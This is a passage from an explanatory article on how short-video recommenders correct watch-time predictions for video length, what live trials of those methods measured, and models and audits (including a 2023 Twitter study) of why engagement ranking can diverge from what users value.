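- length → watch time;
- length → video.

The third arrow means that people spend longer on a long video than on a short one that interests them equally. Zhan and colleagues consider this natural and want to keep it. The fourth means that the service shows long videos more often, and they want to remove this effect. Because length affects both what people see and how long they watch, it is a confounder, a common cause that can make two things look more closely related than they are.

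The standard remedy is called backdoor adjustment. It estimates watch time separately at each length, then averages the estimates according to how common each length is:

E[W | do(U, V)] = Σ P(D = *d*) × E[W | U, V, D = *d*].

Here W is watch time, U the user, V the video and D its length, and the sum runs over all lengths *d*. The "do" means that we are asking what would happen if the service showed this video to this user regardless of its length. In practice D2Q doesn't carry out the averaging. It uses only the estimate for the group of lengths to which the video belongs, in four steps:

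1. Sort all viewings by video length and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. Replace each watch time with its rank in the group, so that 0.8 means at least as long as 80% of the group's viewings.
3. Train a single model to predict these ranks for all the groups.
4. For a new video, predict the rank and convert it back into seconds using the records of the video's own group.

Because D2Q converts its predicted ranks back into seconds, a feed that sorts videos by its output will still favour long ones. If D2Q predicted our three viewings perfectly, it would return 15, 45 and 180 seconds, and the feed would put the ten-minute video first. D2Q predicts watch time more accurately, but to compare videos on equal terms, a service would have to sort them by something like the predicted ranks.

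Zhan and colleagues tested D2Q on 1.35 billion Kuaishou viewings. A model that predicted seconds directly put 68.4% of pairs of viewings in the right order by watch time, compared with 71.5% for D2Q with 30 length groups. Most of the improvement came from predicting ranks instead of seconds, which reached 70.8% even with all viewings in a single group, probably because ranks limit the influence of a few very long viewings. Grouping by length had a larger effect on the average error, which was 36.5 seconds with one group and 26.5 with 30, compared with 28.2 for the direct model.

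Each group must be narrow enough for its videos to be comparable but large enough to give reliable ranks, and in these tests performance was best at around 20 to 30 groups. Jin, Ren and colleagues, in *Invariant Feature Learning for Counterfactual Watch-time Prediction in Video Recommendation*, point out that using one model for every group can distort its predictions, because the users and subjects differ from group to group. They propose training the model on features that carry as little information about length as possible.

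### Finished videos as cut-off observations

Watch Time Gain and D2Q do little to distinguish how much people liked a video they finished. In our example, without replays, Watch Time Gain can't exceed 0.75 for the 15-second clip, 2 for the one-minute video and 4 for the ten-minute video. Someone who loved the clip therefore gets the same 0.75 as someone who barely stayed to the end. D2Q gives everyone who finishes a video of a given length roughly the same high rank.

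In *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024) looked only at finished viewings in data from WeChat and in KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou. In both datasets, people who finished a video liked or forwarded it more often when it was longer. Finishing a short video is therefore weaker evidence of interest than finishing a long one, as Facebook argued in 2017.

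Their solution is to estimate the counterfactual watch time mentioned earlier: how long the person would have watched if the video had been long enough. What the service records is

observed watch time = the smaller of counterfactual watch time and video length.

When someone stops a video before the end, the time they watched is the same as the time they would have watched if the video were longer. When they finish it, the service knows only that they would have watched for at least that long. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and Zhao and colleagues borrow their statistical methods. Training penalizes the model for any error on an unfinished viewing, but on a finished one it mainly penalizes the model for underestimating the person's interest.

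To connect watch time with interest, the paper treats the viewer as someone who weighs enjoyment against effort. After *w* seconds, the viewer has gained a total reward of *a* × log(*w* + 1) at a total cost of *c* × *w*, where *a* is higher for a more interested viewer. Each further second brings a reward of *a* / (*w* + 1), which shrinks as the video goes on, while the cost per second stays at *c*. A rational viewer stops when the two are equal, so

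counterfactual watch time = *a* / *c* − 1.

For example, let *c* be 0.02. A viewer with *a* = 1 would like to watch for 49 seconds, and a viewer with *a* = 0.4 would like to watch for 19. Both finish a 15-second clip, so the service records 15 seconds for each. On a one-minute video, it records 49 seconds for the first viewer and 19 for the second.

Two patterns in the data fit this account. People replay short videos more often than long ones, as if the short ones had ended too soon. And watch times for 30-second videos cluster near zero and near the full length, as they would if desired watch times followed a bell-shaped curve cut off by the end of the video. The second pattern is weak evidence, because it would also appear if people decided in the first few seconds whether to keep watching.

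The model's assumptions are more doubtful for some videos than for others. It assumes that enjoyment per second falls from the start, but a joke's best moment may come at the end, and a recipe may be useless without its last step. It also assumes that how long someone wants to watch doesn't depend on the video's length. But creators fit their material to the length of the video, and a 15-second joke stretched to three minutes would be a different and probably worse video.

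The offline test of whether the model identifies interest is partly circular, because the paper defines interest by watch time. Its threshold is the watch time that 70% of viewings fall below. A viewing counts as showing interest if it passes the threshold, or if the person finishes a video too short to reach it. Anyone who finishes a five-second clip therefore counts as interested, although the paper began with evidence that finishing a short clip is a weaker sign of interest.

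In the WeChat data, 45.5% of viewings were complete. With two of the three base models, the earlier methods Watch Time Gain and D2Q both ordered viewings by watch time less accurately than a model that predicted seconds. This is the kind of failure to expect when a method can't distinguish among people who finished.

*SWaT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and two universities, handles length more directly. It divides the playing time into stretches and estimates how likely the user is to watch each one. In one version, if the user has an 80% chance of watching a video's first ten seconds and a 50% chance of watching the next ten, the expected watch time is 8 + 5 = 13 seconds. The chances drop after a short video ends, so the same model can handle videos of any length. Like D2Q, it predicts watch time in seconds, so a feed that ranks by its predictions gives long videos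 the same advantage.

### Comparing a viewing with the same video and the same viewer

Length is only one influence on watch time. Viewers' habits also affect it, since some people watch nearly everything to the end and others skip constantly. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to correct for many such influences at once. The paper, from TikTok's developer ByteDance, appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026.

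The method ranks each viewing twice. The first rank compares it with other people's viewings of the same video. The video's length, subject and creator are the same for everyone, so they can't explain why one person watched longer than another. The second rank compares the viewing with the same person's viewings of other videos, which removes the effect of that person's general habits. Because those videos differ in length, the researchers first divide them into about four length groups.

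To combine the ranks, they convert each into a standardised score *z*, using the bell-shaped normal distribution, and calculate

combined *z* = (*z* for the user + *z* for the video) ÷ √2.

The combined score is then converted back into a percentile rank. For example, a viewing at the 84th percentile for the user and the 50th for the video has scores of about 1 and 0. The combined score is 0.71, which corresponds to the 76th percentile.

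Comparing people who watched the same video removes the effect of the video's quality along with those of its length and subject. If nearly everyone stays for an excellent documentary and nearly everyone leaves a dull one early, the ranks within each video still run from the bottom to the top. The first rank can therefore show who liked the documentary more than other viewers did, but not that it was the better video. The second rank keeps some of that information, because each person's viewings of the two videos are ranked against each other. Whether a service should remove quality depends on what the score is for. Removing it may help match videos to people's particular tastes, but a feed that ignored quality entirely would recommend many bad videos.

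Liu and colleagues also state that the ranks average one half and do not depend on the video or user. This is exactly true only if watch times never tie. Many people watch short videos to the end, so their watch times tie and it is still hard to tell them apart.

In an offline test on KuaiRand, the combined method predicted watch time with an average error of about 18 seconds, compared with 21.5 for a simple model that predicted seconds. It also did better than D2Q and the counterfactual model. Researchers who propose a method usually find that it wins, and their results for the other methods don't always agree. With the same type of network and similar extracts from KuaiRand, Zhao and colleagues found that the counterfactual model's average error was 0.7 seconds lower than D2Q's, while Liu and colleagues found almost no difference. In both papers, the counterfactual model was better than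 D2Q at ordering viewings.

### What the live trials measured

Offline tests usually measure a method's average error and whether it orders items correctly. Both measures favor methods that reproduce recorded watch time, even though the researchers consider watch time distorted. Live trials can show what happens when a service changes its recommendations, and several companies have run them.

| Method | Trial | Change in watch time | Other changes |
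|---|---|---|---|
| D2Q (Zhan and colleagues) | Kuaishou, 24 hours | +0.746% | None significant in likes, follows, shares or comments |
| Counterfactual watch time (Zhao and colleagues) | Commercial video platform, one week | +2.9% | Valid views +2.5%, click-through rate +0.3% |
| Combined relative advantage (Liu and colleagues) | Large short-video platform | +0.325% | Finished plays +1.11%, skip rate −0.86%, active days +0.029% |

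The percentages are not directly comparable because each company started from a different system. D2Q's gain was large for Kuaishou, where a typical algorithm improvement adds around 0.1%, and the company adopted the method.

These trials show that the corrections help a service predict and hold attention. Zhan and colleagues use total watch time as their live measure because a feed with better predictions will place videos with long watch times higher, so watch time should rise if their method predicts well. That rise doesn't show whether users were better off, and none of the three trials reports asking them.

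The other results add a little evidence. Kuaishou's users watched more but did not like, share or follow significantly more, although one day may be too short to detect small changes. In the ByteDance trial, people finished more videos and skipped fewer. Better matches explain this more easily than a switch to shorter videos does. The number of videos watched rose by only 0.07%, so the average viewing became slightly longer. The rise in active days is the most encouraging figure, but it amounts to about one extra day in every 3,400, and the paper gives no margin of error.

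Length also doesn't account for all the errors in watch-time predictions. *DADF* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a Kuaishou model overestimated short viewings and underestimated long ones, and that the pattern remained when the videos were divided into four groups by length. Some of this error is unavoidable because no model can predict every phone call or change of mood. The paper's correction adjusts an existing model's predictions without replacing the model. It raised average time spent per device by between 0.2% and 0.65% in three live trials, and Kuaishou then applied it to all its traffic.

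Chang and colleagues describe Google's system for YouTube Shorts and, unusually, report a live result other than more viewing. One part of the model predicts each user response from only the video's length, the user's general habits and the circumstances of the session. A second part models what the first leaves unexplained, and the feed ranks videos by the second part's scores. The model's predicted watch time still rises with length, but the consumption score used for ranking stays roughly flat.

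The new model was slightly worse overall than the previous system at predicting which videos people would finish. It was better for videos over 60 seconds and worse for shorter ones. The engineers think the old system had been relying on the fact that people finish short videos more often. If so, some loss of accuracy was worth accepting. In a 14-day trial, the change raised what the paper calls a "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%. The paper doesn't define that metric, so outsiders can't tell whether it reflects what viewers said or is only another combination of behavioral measures.

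## Why can a feed that raises engagement leave its users worse off?

Correcting for length makes a feed better at predicting and holding attention. Whether this is good for users depends on whether they benefit from what holds their attention. Companies that rank by engagement assume that they do, at least on average, and the argument for this assumption is stronger than critics often acknowledge.

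### The case for trusting behaviour

People know their own tastes, moods and spare time better than any company does, and they use that knowledge when they choose what to watch. An engineer who overrules their choices in the name of quality may only be imposing a different taste. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), a note by the 2024 workshop paper's first author, reports that hard-headed engineers at platforms often reason this way and regard judging quality as paternalistic.

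Asking people what they want is hard, as Kuaishou's response rates showed, and the answers aren't clearly more reliable than behaviour. In Cunningham's experience, answers to most survey questions correlate highly with engagement, and people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Where people's answers and behaviour differ, their answers may be the less accurate guide to what they want.

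Users can also leave a feed that makes them worse off. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this argument in a trial over harm to young users. If people were having a bad experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" Fortune (2026) reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had testified a week earlier that profiting at users' expense is bad for the company in the long run. Experiments give the argument some support. Cunningham writes that engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1% to 9% more daily active users in the long term than chronological ones, and 10% to 99% more time spent.

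The classic objection to revealed preference, made by the economist Amartya Sen in the 1970s, is that a choice shows which option someone picked but not how they feel about it. Someone who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper, applies this to feeds by listing six possible reasons why a viewer skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. In three of them, the viewer would rather see something else.

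This shows only that a feed's inferences about people can be wrong. If its mistakes were random, they would largely cancel out over many observations. For higher engagement to make people worse off, the mistakes must tend in one direction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) suggests that when people act often and quickly, their behaviour mostly reflects fast emotional reactions, so algorithms learn more from those than from considered judgements. This could bias the mistakes in one direction.

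### A session that outlasts its value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. A well-meaning host who refills the bowl because the guest ate so many could make things worse. The paper likewise assumes a company that wants only to make its users happy, to show that the problem doesn't depend on greed.

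In the paper's model, each user has two selves. "System 1" is impulsive, and "system 2" thinks ahead. The user sees items one after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- *v*, the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more;
- *W*, the value of doing something else instead;
- *q*, the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more;
- *p*, the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

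Kleinberg and colleagues call *q* the "span" of the content and *p* its "moreishness", as with food that makes people want another bite.

On average, system 2 wants 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*) items, and each gives the user *v* − *W* more than the alternative would. After that, further items are worth nothing to system 2, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook system 1. This adds *p* + *p*² + … = *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs the user *W*, the value of what they could have been doing. Therefore

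expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Users decide with System 2 whether to open the app, and they know what to expect on average. If the expected benefit is negative, they stay away, and both quantities are zero. The table shows some results for *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Span (*q*) | Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Benefit |
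|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | **10** | **0** |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | **10** | **10** |

Suppose a company makes its content steadily more moreish without changing anything else. Sessions grow from five items to ten, which looks like success, but the user's benefit falls from 5 to 0. After one more increase, the most engaged user quits. In the last row, sessions are also ten items long, but the user enjoys every item and benefits by 10, so session length alone can't distinguish this feed from the one with a benefit of 0.

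In the model, people keep using a product as long as it is better than their alternatives, which also answers Zuckerberg's question. The user with eight-item sessions keeps coming back for a benefit of 2, although a less moreish feed would give them 5. Because users can leave, a service can't stay worse than nothing on average, but it can still be worse than it could be.

### When more engagement is better

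In this model, moreishness can benefit users if gripping content is also more valuable. Suppose each item's value is 2 + *p* instead of a constant 2, with *q* still at 0.8. As *p* rises from 0 to 0.55, the benefit rises from 5 to about 6.5 and sessions lengthen from 5 items to 6.2. As *p* rises further, sessions grow to about 14.5 items, but the benefit falls to zero. A company with a dull feed would therefore be right to raise engagement for a while, and removing everything moreish would make users worse off.

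A feed can also leave users worse off without exploiting impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. For example, a concise set of lessons might have a value of 2 per item and a span of 0.8, and a padded set a value of 1.4 and a span of 0.9. With *p* at zero, learners watch ten items of the padded set instead of five of the concise one because they take longer to get what they came for, but their benefit is 4 instead of 5.

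Conversely, the paper proves that maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Defenders and critics of engagement ranking therefore disagree partly about what content is available to recommend. A company could get some evidence about its own content by inserting a break into the feed. The break gives users who were merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who still want more will carry on. If many leave, the content was probably moreish. This inference assumes that breaks affect users in this way, which session data can't establish.

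The model also assumes that users form no habits, that every item comes from the same unchanging mix, and that users know roughly how long they will get stuck. The last assumption keeps the benefit from falling below zero. Someone who expects a moreishness of 0.5 when it is really 0.9 will open the app expecting a benefit of 4 and lose 4 instead. Real users may therefore be worse off than the model allows.

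The losses also look larger because of the assumption that items watched after system 2 would have stopped are worthless, however much system 1 enjoys them. If each were worth 0.5, the ten-item session with *p* = 5/6 would have a benefit of 2.5 instead of 0. If each were worth as much as the alternative, watching them would not leave the user worse off.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose thoughtful system 2 decides whether to engage and whose impulsive system 1 decides for how long. The paper's example is someone who wants calm music while working, on a service that gains from longer autoplay. Suppose lively songs keep this person listening for ten tracks and calm songs for four. Even if the person always accepts calm songs, the service does better by offering them only when the person accepts lively songs less than 40% of the time.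 Users can therefore get the feed they want, but only by repeatedly refusing music they feel like hearing.

### Temptation and the alternatives to the feed

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, study which item a person picks instead of how long they stay. Each item has an "enrichment", the value a person gets from consuming it, and a "temptation", an immediate appeal that adds nothing to that value. Both differ from person to person. People pick the option with the highest choice score,

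choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to enrichment when they choose. Their options always include something outside the service, such as sleep, homework or a rival app.

Suppose λ, the weight on enrichment, is 0.25, and the weight on temptation is 0.75. One user would otherwise gamble online (enrichment −2, temptation 6, score 4). Another would otherwise study for an exam (enrichment 9, temptation 2, score 3.75).

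| Recommended item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | What the gambler does | What the student does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 8 | 1 | 2.75 | Gambles (−2) | Studies (**9**) |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 | Watches (**5**) | Watches (5) |
| Cat video | 1 | 9 | 7 | Watches (1) | Watches (1) |

Recommending the most enriching item is the worst choice for the gambler, who ignores it. The popular science show is less enriching but tempting enough to compete for the gambler's attention. For the student, the lecture is best because it is easy to resist. Adding the cat video to any of these lists leaves both users with an enrichment of 1. In this model, an extra option can do unlimited harm if it is tempting and bad enough, whereas in an ordinary model of choice it can't hurt, since people can ignore it.

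The paper uses an anecdote to show how worthy lists fail. One of the three researchers joined Netflix when it still sent DVDs by mail, and ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*. The researcher returned the disc unwatched four months later, and eventually saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, for a service that knows everything except which alternative the user has at a given moment, a simple rule is best. It recommends whichever item has the highest value of

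P(chosen) × item's enrichment + P(not chosen) × average enrichment of the alternatives.

A service must estimate these quantities. The paper proposes using clicks and ratings together, on the assumption that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. The service also needs information about the alternatives, perhaps from a short survey.

The paper tested the rule on 1,000 simulated users, where it beat every other method, as expected from the proof. When the service's items were more enriching than the alternatives, recommending by clicks or by pure temptation left users better off than recommending by ratings or by pure enrichment, because it kept them away from something worse. When the alternatives were more enriching, click-based recommendations mainly kept users from them. Whether an engaging feed helps someone therefore depends partly on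 what it displaces, which the service doesn't normally observe.

The rule also beat other methods in a test on MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings, but this is weak evidence about real viewers. The data don't record which films people were shown but didn't choose, so the researchers simulated those choices. They assumed that ratings measured enrichment exactly, estimated each film's temptation, and treated those estimates as the truth when comparing methods. The test therefore shows that the rule works when film ratings are realistic and the model is correct. The researchers say the model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people consume a post almost as soon as they see it.

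### Which self should count?

Both models measure benefit by what the thoughtful self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the "actual" ones. Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that every recommender has to serve one self or the other, and that users asked at the start would always choose the version of the service that resists temptation. But this follows only because they assume the thoughtful self answers. Someone interrupted in the middle of a funny video might choose differently.

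Brown offers a philosophical defence based on Harry Frankfurt's work. People have desires about their own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. According to Frankfurt, people who act against these higher-order wishes are estranged from themselves. On this view, a feed that learns only from behaviour will frustrate its users' higher-order wishes, because it can't observe them.

Yet Brown also gives reasons not to treat the thoughtful self as a fixed authority. People form some preferences only when somebody asks. Brown imagines a frustrated lawyer who comes to want to be a painter after a colleague asks about her career. A survey or settings page might also help create the preference it records. Behaviour can also reveal things that reflection has missed. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after noticing what Netflix and Spotify kept recommending to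 her. Brown points out that such inferences are risky because users can't see why they got a recommendation, which may have had nothing to do with their own behaviour.

The case against engagement holds if the thoughtful self's wishes count for something and the impulsive self's enjoyment doesn't fully make up for what the person gives up, even if both selves are real. This is plausible for someone who regularly stays up later than they intended, but less so for someone who feels guilty about an hour of harmless fun.

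### A loss without any temptation

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who have no inner conflict and always pick what is best for them, and finds that ranking by engagement still serves them badly.

On each visit, the service offers two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to every user. Niche items are worth −1 to most users and a great deal to a few, averaging zero across all users. For example, if one user in 1,000 loves the niche, its items are worth 999 to that user. The value of each option, including picking neither, also varies randomly from visit to visit. Engagement is the number of visits on which the user picks something.

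With two popular items, users pick something on 84% of visits. If the service replaces one of them with a niche item, the figure falls to 76% for most people and rises to nearly 100% for those who love the niche. For niche lovers, discovering something worth 999 therefore raises the metric by 16 percentage points. If they are rare enough, the service maximises engagement by never showing niche items.

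Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that begins with one item of each type. If the user's choices make a love of the niche seem less likely than it did at the outset, the service switches to popular items only. When niche lovers are very rare, a single refusal is enough, and about 91% of uninterested users refuse on the first visit. The results depend on how much the company cares about later visits:

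| Weight of each visit relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The experiment is brief, so a patient company gives up almost no engagement for a 53% gain in average benefit. The whole gain goes to a tiny minority who value the niche enormously in the model, while nearly everyone else does slightly worse during the experiment. The average benefit per visit is about 1.86 with popular items only. Niche lovers add 1 to it however rare they are, because in the model each of them values the niche more as their number shrinks. The 53% figure therefore means less to anyone who doubts that one person's large gain can outweigh small losses to a thousand others.

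The conflict also disappears if the minority is larger. With a weight of 0.99, the paper's formulas imply that the experiment would raise engagement once more than about one user in 160 loved the niche. A company pursuing only engagement would then find these users if it experimented enough. In further simulations, the researchers used other distributions of niche values and a policy that was given no information about them in advance. Giving up a little engagement still produced a large gain in benefit, but only when few enough people liked the niche.

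More generally, a click has a maximum value. It counts the same whether the user slightly prefers an item to doing nothing or will remember it for years, so a feed that maximises clicks does little to favour memorable items. Watch time is less limited in this way, but one play of a three-minute song still counts for at most three minutes, however good the song is.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms that can produce this effect. The simplest comes from selection and can occur even when users aren't impulsive and creators aren't trying to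 game the metric.

Suppose that an item's engagement score is its value to the user plus an unrelated error, and that both follow normal distributions with the same variance. An item can score highly because it is valuable or because its error is large, and on average both contribute equally. An item that scores 2 points above average is therefore likely to be only 1 point above average in value. The general formula, which appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on training AI systems, is

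expected value = average value + (score − average score) × Var(value) / [Var(value) + Var(error)].

If the variances are both 1 and a feed shows the top 1% of items by score, those items will average about 3.8 points above the mean in score and about 1.9 above the mean in value. Picking the top 1% by value would raise the average value to about 2.7 above the mean. Users get half the value they would expect from the scores, but 71% of the maximum possible, which is much better than a random selection would give them.

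This form of Goodhart's law causes disappointment rather than harm, because a higher score still means a higher expected value. *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest form to deal with, since the company can discount each score according to how noisy it is. If every score is equally noisy, though, discounting gives the company a more realistic idea of how good the feed is but doesn't change the feed's order.

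For higher scores to mean *lower* value, the error has to be related to value or behave very differently from a normal distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allow the two to be related. In the normal case, each extra point of score changes the expected value by

[Var(value) + Cov] / [Var(value) + Var(error) + 2 × Cov],

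where Cov is the covariance of value and error, which is negative if items with large positive errors tend to have low value. Suppose value has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4, and the covariance is −1.5. The result is −0.25, so an item that scores 4 points above average is likely to be 1 point *below* average in value. This can't happen if value varies more than error does. It can if some features that contribute little to value, such as withheld endings or provocation, have a large effect on engagement and are common in bad items.

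The size of the error probably depends on the type of content. Cunningham argues that engagement measures an immediate reaction, which works well enough for jokes and pictures but not for factual claims, because users can't see whether a claim is true. He compares this to selling apples by looks alone, which would fill shops with beautiful apples that have little taste.

Extreme errors in the metric can also harm users. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) consider values between 0 and 1, measured with errors that follow a power law, which makes very large errors much more common than under a normal distribution. As selection becomes stricter, expected value first rises and then falls back to the average, because an enormous score is almost certainly due to error. If the worst items are also the most prone to extreme errors, stricter selection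 can lower expected value without limit.

The paper suggests that when the error follows a power law, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive, even if score and value have a correlation of 0.9. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. X's feed is roughly that selective, showing 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommender whose users gradually come to prefer whatever it has been showing them. The designers underestimate this effect when they test 100,000 candidate algorithms. Test scores correlate with true satisfaction at 0.8, yet the algorithm with the best test score achieves a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best available algorithm. The gap is this large largely because the paper's satisfaction formula gives enormous rewards for near-perfect matches. The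 researchers say the example isn't compelling evidence about what happens in practice.

It isn't clear that engagement metrics have such extreme errors. A predicted probability can't exceed 100%, and the fraction of a video watched can do so only through replays, so the error in one user's score for one video is limited. Total hours watched or total shares are less constrained, and extreme errors may matter more when a company uses these totals to choose between whole algorithms. For an ordinary ranking, the covariance is probably the more important unknown, and estimating it requires data on what people value as well as what they do.

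## How far does engagement depart from what people say they value?

To measure how closely engagement follows value, researchers need to know what people do, or what a feed predicts they will do, and what those same people think of the items. Researchers outside the company rarely have both. The fullest attempt is an audit of Twitter (now X) from early 2023.

### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for people with the tweets they would have seen in a chronological feed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

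The participants were 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they completed 1,730 surveys, up to four each. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in a participant's engagement-ranked feed while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both lists. The survey mixed the two lists in random order so that participants couldn't tell from a tweet's position which feed it came from.

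For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy its author seemed, and how strongly they felt the same four emotions after reading it. They also said whether it concerned a political or social issue. If it did, they said how far left or right it leaned, whether it expressed anger, frustration or hostility towards the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Finally, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Milli and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and main analysis, which left them little room to pick out favourable results.

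The table gives the difference between the engagement-ranked feed and the chronological one, in SDs.

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | **+0.75** |
| Sadness expressed | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| Anxiety expressed | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Happiness expressed | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.38 |
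| Sadness felt | +0.09 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Anxiety felt | +0.12 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Happiness felt | +0.12 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | **−0.18** |

The tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (both +0.24 SD). Participants saw such hostility in about 8.5% of the chronological tweets and 11.6% of the algorithm's. After reading the algorithm's tweets, they felt worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08 SD).

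The effects can sound bigger than they are because these SDs measure variation between participants' averages, which vary less than individual tweets do. The 0.47 SD increase in expressed anger is about 0.19 points on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely".

The algorithm left readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected the increase in happiness, but they had also expected the other three emotions to decrease, because companies test their feeds for retention and people presumably come back to what cheers them up.

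The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether engagement is a good proxy for what people value. Participants wanted the algorithm's selection very slightly more than the chronological one over all tweets, but less for political tweets. If "no" counts as −1 and "yes" as 1, political tweets averaged 0.52 in the chronological feed and 0.47 in the engagement-ranked one. Both averages are about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes", so on average participants did want the political tweets they got.

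This is still a poor result for the algorithm, which used a detailed record of each person's behaviour but did worse at choosing political tweets than a feed sorted only by time. Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that people spend more time on the service with the engagement-ranked feed. The extra time evidently did not depend on showing people tweets they wanted much more than those in the time-sorted feed.

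The survey's participants were younger than American Twitter users in general, and 77% leaned left. The survey also made them consider every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past. The chronological feed reflects more than users' own choices, because an algorithm that shows people new accounts influences whom they follow.

### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on participants' stated preferences. They pooled each participant's tweets from both feeds, ranked them by whether the participant said they wanted tweets like them, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. The resulting tweets were less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than those in Twitter's feed, and happier.

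A drawback of the simulated feed was that it showed readers fewer tweets by their political opponents, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility fell because the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed did not significantly improve readers' opinion of their opponents compared with Twitter's own ranking.

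This part of the analysis was exploratory. The simulation ranked tweets by answers that participants had already given, which made its task easier than that of a real service, which would have to predict the answers. But it had fewer than 20 different tweets to choose from, about half of them selected for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed contained far less hostility and did not show people more of their own side.

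The simulation complicates a popular explanation of the gap. Agan, Davenport and colleagues argued in *Automating Automaticity* (2023) that snap decisions are more prejudiced than considered ones, so an algorithm that learns from automatic behaviour will pick up prejudices that its users would reject on reflection. Milli and colleagues report that the 2023 study found that ranking by engagement on Facebook increased people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. On Twitter, with groups defined by politics, ranking by stated preference increased exposure to people's own side. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly a deliberate preference. People may be comfortable ignoring supporters of the other party even if they would feel uneasy about ignoring a friend of another race.

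### Audits since 2023

X has since replaced the algorithm that Milli and colleagues tested. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weight on a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5 by August 2026. People naturally reply when provoked, so the current feed may favour angry tweets less. We can't infer how much less from the weights alone, because the predictions changed too.

Newer audits mostly use automated accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a method in which AI agents run accounts on X and browse both the For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The method then compares how often a given type of content appears in each feed. For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a difference between the feeds could come from the larger pool of posts as well as from the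 ranking.

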